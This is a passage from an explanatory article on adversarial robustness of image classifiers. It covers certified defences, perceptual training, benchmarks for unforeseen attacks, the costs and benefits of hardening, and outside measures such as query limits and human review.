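The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker finds $\delta$, so it covers FGSM, PGD, query attacks and methods not yet invented, as long as the change is small enough in $L_2$.

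A guarantee within an $L_2$ radius of 1.16 covers a small part of what an attacker might do. If the attacker changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image equally, this radius allows a change of $1.16/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.021$ per value, or about 5/255. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the same radius allows only about 0.76/255 per value, less than one brightness step. The guarantee doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, because that changes three colour values from 0 to 1 and has an $L_2$ size of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$.

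More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the image harder to recognise. The certificate takes a lot of computation, because $p_A$ and $p_B$ have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to issue certificates with 99.9% confidence. With that many copies, the certified radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ is at most about 1.9, even if all the copies get the same answer. On ImageNet, they certified 49% accuracy for $L_2$ changes of up to 0.5.

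Other methods prove robustness without random sampling. RobustBench includes one CIFAR-10 network with a proven accuracy of 32.24% at an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its worst-case accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, far fewer than the best PGD-trained network classifies correctly under attack.

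Another approach limits how much a network can magnify a change. If the distance between two outputs is never more than $L$ times the distance between their inputs, $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant of the network. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) considers a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ that turns an image into a list of features, followed by a simple classifier. If no change of size up to $\varepsilon$ in the features alters the classifier's answer, then no change of size up to $\varepsilon/L$ in the image alters it either. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and $L = 4$, the answer stays the same for any image change of size up to 0.5.

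This is a guarantee only if $L$ holds everywhere around the image. Khan and colleagues encouraged a low $L$ by checking random points during training, so their results measure robustness but don't guarantee it. On handwritten digits, their best system kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.20, while the systems without the Lipschitz training failed almost completely.

### Preparing for unfamiliar changes

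A defender could also choose a perturbation set that is closer to "anything a person would not notice". Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tried this in 2021 with perceptual adversarial training. They measured the distance between two images by running both through a neural network and comparing its internal activations:

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the scaled list of activations for image $x$. In the paper's study of human judgements, this distance matched fairly well with what people noticed. The training attack can add noise, shift pixels or alter colours as it looks for the image with the highest loss within a given distance of the original.

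On CIFAR-10, the best version of perceptual training kept 27.8% accuracy when the attacker could choose between $L_\infty$, $L_2$, spatial and colour changes for each image, compared with 1.0% for ordinary $L_\infty$ training. Perceptual training had used none of these four attacks, so its protection did carry over to unfamiliar ones. But the model was much less accurate than the $L_\infty$-trained one on clean images (71.6% compared with 86.8%) and under the $L_\infty$ attack (28.7% compared with 49.0%).

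A strong attack designed for the perceptual distance lowered the network's accuracy to 9.8%. Khan and colleagues compare this with a later classifier by Voráček and Hein, which has 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy under a perceptual distance. The certificate is a large improvement, but it depends on how well the distance matches human perception. If people cannot see a change that the distance treats as large, the certificate does not cover it.

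Kaufmann and colleagues built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, to test how well defences handle unforeseen attacks. It adds eighteen attacks that do not use the usual norms, including ones that overlay optimised patterns of snow or wood grain. Designers are supposed to test their defences on these attacks without training on them. The team found that existing measures, such as $L_\infty$ accuracy, did not capture robustness to unforeseen attacks, and that some other training strategies did better than standard adversarial training.

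The benchmark's main score averages accuracy over eight of the attacks, so it is better suited to comparing general robustness than to estimating the worst case.

Training larger networks on more data has improved protection against some changes left out of training. Wang and colleagues trained only on $L_\infty$ changes, but their largest network kept 70.4% accuracy under $L_2$ changes of up to 2 and 46.7% under $L_1$ changes of up to 75. The previous bests for networks trained this way were 56.2% and 33.8%. These limits are fairly mild for such large images. An $L_2$ change of 2, spread evenly, is 1.3 brightness steps per value, and Croce and Hein used a much larger $L_1$ limit when they found that two older ImageNet networks failed on every image. Noise within these limits is also much more like the training attack than a rotation or a change of colour is.

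### The value of narrow hardening

Hardening against a single weak attack can still make other attacks less effective. In the deepfake study, training on FGSM images roughly halved the success of PGD images made on an unhardened detector. An attacker who copies a published attack and can't adapt it may give up.

This benefit depends on who the attackers are. Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2022 that real attackers mostly use simple tricks against machine-learning systems and rarely compute gradients. A filter trained on last week's spam trick may therefore stop many spammers, but hardening an image classifier against FGSM may stop hardly anyone because so few attackers would have used it. Narrow hardening is most useful when the defender has seen people use the attack.

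A hardened classifier can also be a starting point for further training. Wang and colleagues trained first on weak attacks and then on stronger ones. Croce and Hein took networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks and quickly converted them to resist several norms by training on more varied attacks. Both groups retested their networks after the further training.

The greatest danger is that people trust the defence too much. Suppose an undefended classifier is wrong on 900 of 1,000 inputs altered by a new attack, and staff who check its answers catch 80% of those errors. Then 180 errors get through. Hardening halves the classifier's errors to 450, which would leave only 90 after checking. But if the company tests the hardened classifier with the old attack, expects only ten errors as a result, and stops checking, all 450 get through, which is more than the 180 that got through before hardening.

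Some published defences gave almost no protection. RobustBench lists four with accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35% under AutoAttack, although they classify 89% to 94% of clean images correctly.

Even a good defence may not be worth its cost in clean accuracy. Compare the best hardened CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary one that gets 99.5% of clean images right and none of the attacked ones. If a fraction $a$ of inputs are adversarial, hardening gives higher overall accuracy when

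$$93.68(1-a) + 73.71a > 99.5(1-a).$$

This requires $a$ to be above 7.3%, and few systems receive that many adversarial inputs. But successful attacks often do more harm than ordinary mistakes. If each one does 100 times as much harm, hardening is worthwhile once about 0.08% of inputs are adversarial. An identity-checking system could therefore reasonably be hardened even if a photo-sorting program is not.

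### Measures outside the classifier

A defender can also make attacks harder without changing the classifier, for example by keeping its parameters secret. When Mądry and colleagues built 7-step PGD examples on a separately trained copy of their hardened network, the target classified 64.2% of them correctly, compared with 50.0% when the attack used the target's own parameters. But an attacker who could repeat the training still did far better than one who built examples on an ordinary network.

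Limiting queries makes it harder to estimate gradients from a classifier's outputs. Estimating one gradient value by value for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries, which would take two months at a limit of 100 a day. But more efficient attacks need fewer queries, and an attacker with a hundred accounts could collect the same outputs in a day. Query limits also do little against transfer attacks, as the 2017 competition showed.

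A service can also look for long series of nearly identical images, which many attacks submit. Defences of this kind stopped almost all of the standard query attacks their designers tried. In 2023, Feng and colleagues adapted those attacks to learn how similar queries could be before the service flagged them, and to make their queries different enough to avoid this. Success rates rose from almost zero to almost 100% on several datasets.

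Human review relies on a different kind of judgement. The people in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues did better on attacked images than the best network. But people can't check everything. If a system sends them only the inputs the classifier scores with low confidence, an attacker can avoid review by making the classifier confidently wrong.

Checking a random sample of inputs avoids this weakness, because changing an image doesn't affect its chance of selection. If reviewers check 1% of inputs, an attacker with 500 successful examples has less than a 1% chance of avoiding review entirely, while an attacker who needs only one success has a 99% chance. Random checks therefore help against spam and large-scale fraud, but where one mistake could do serious harm, someone needs to check each decision before it takes effect.
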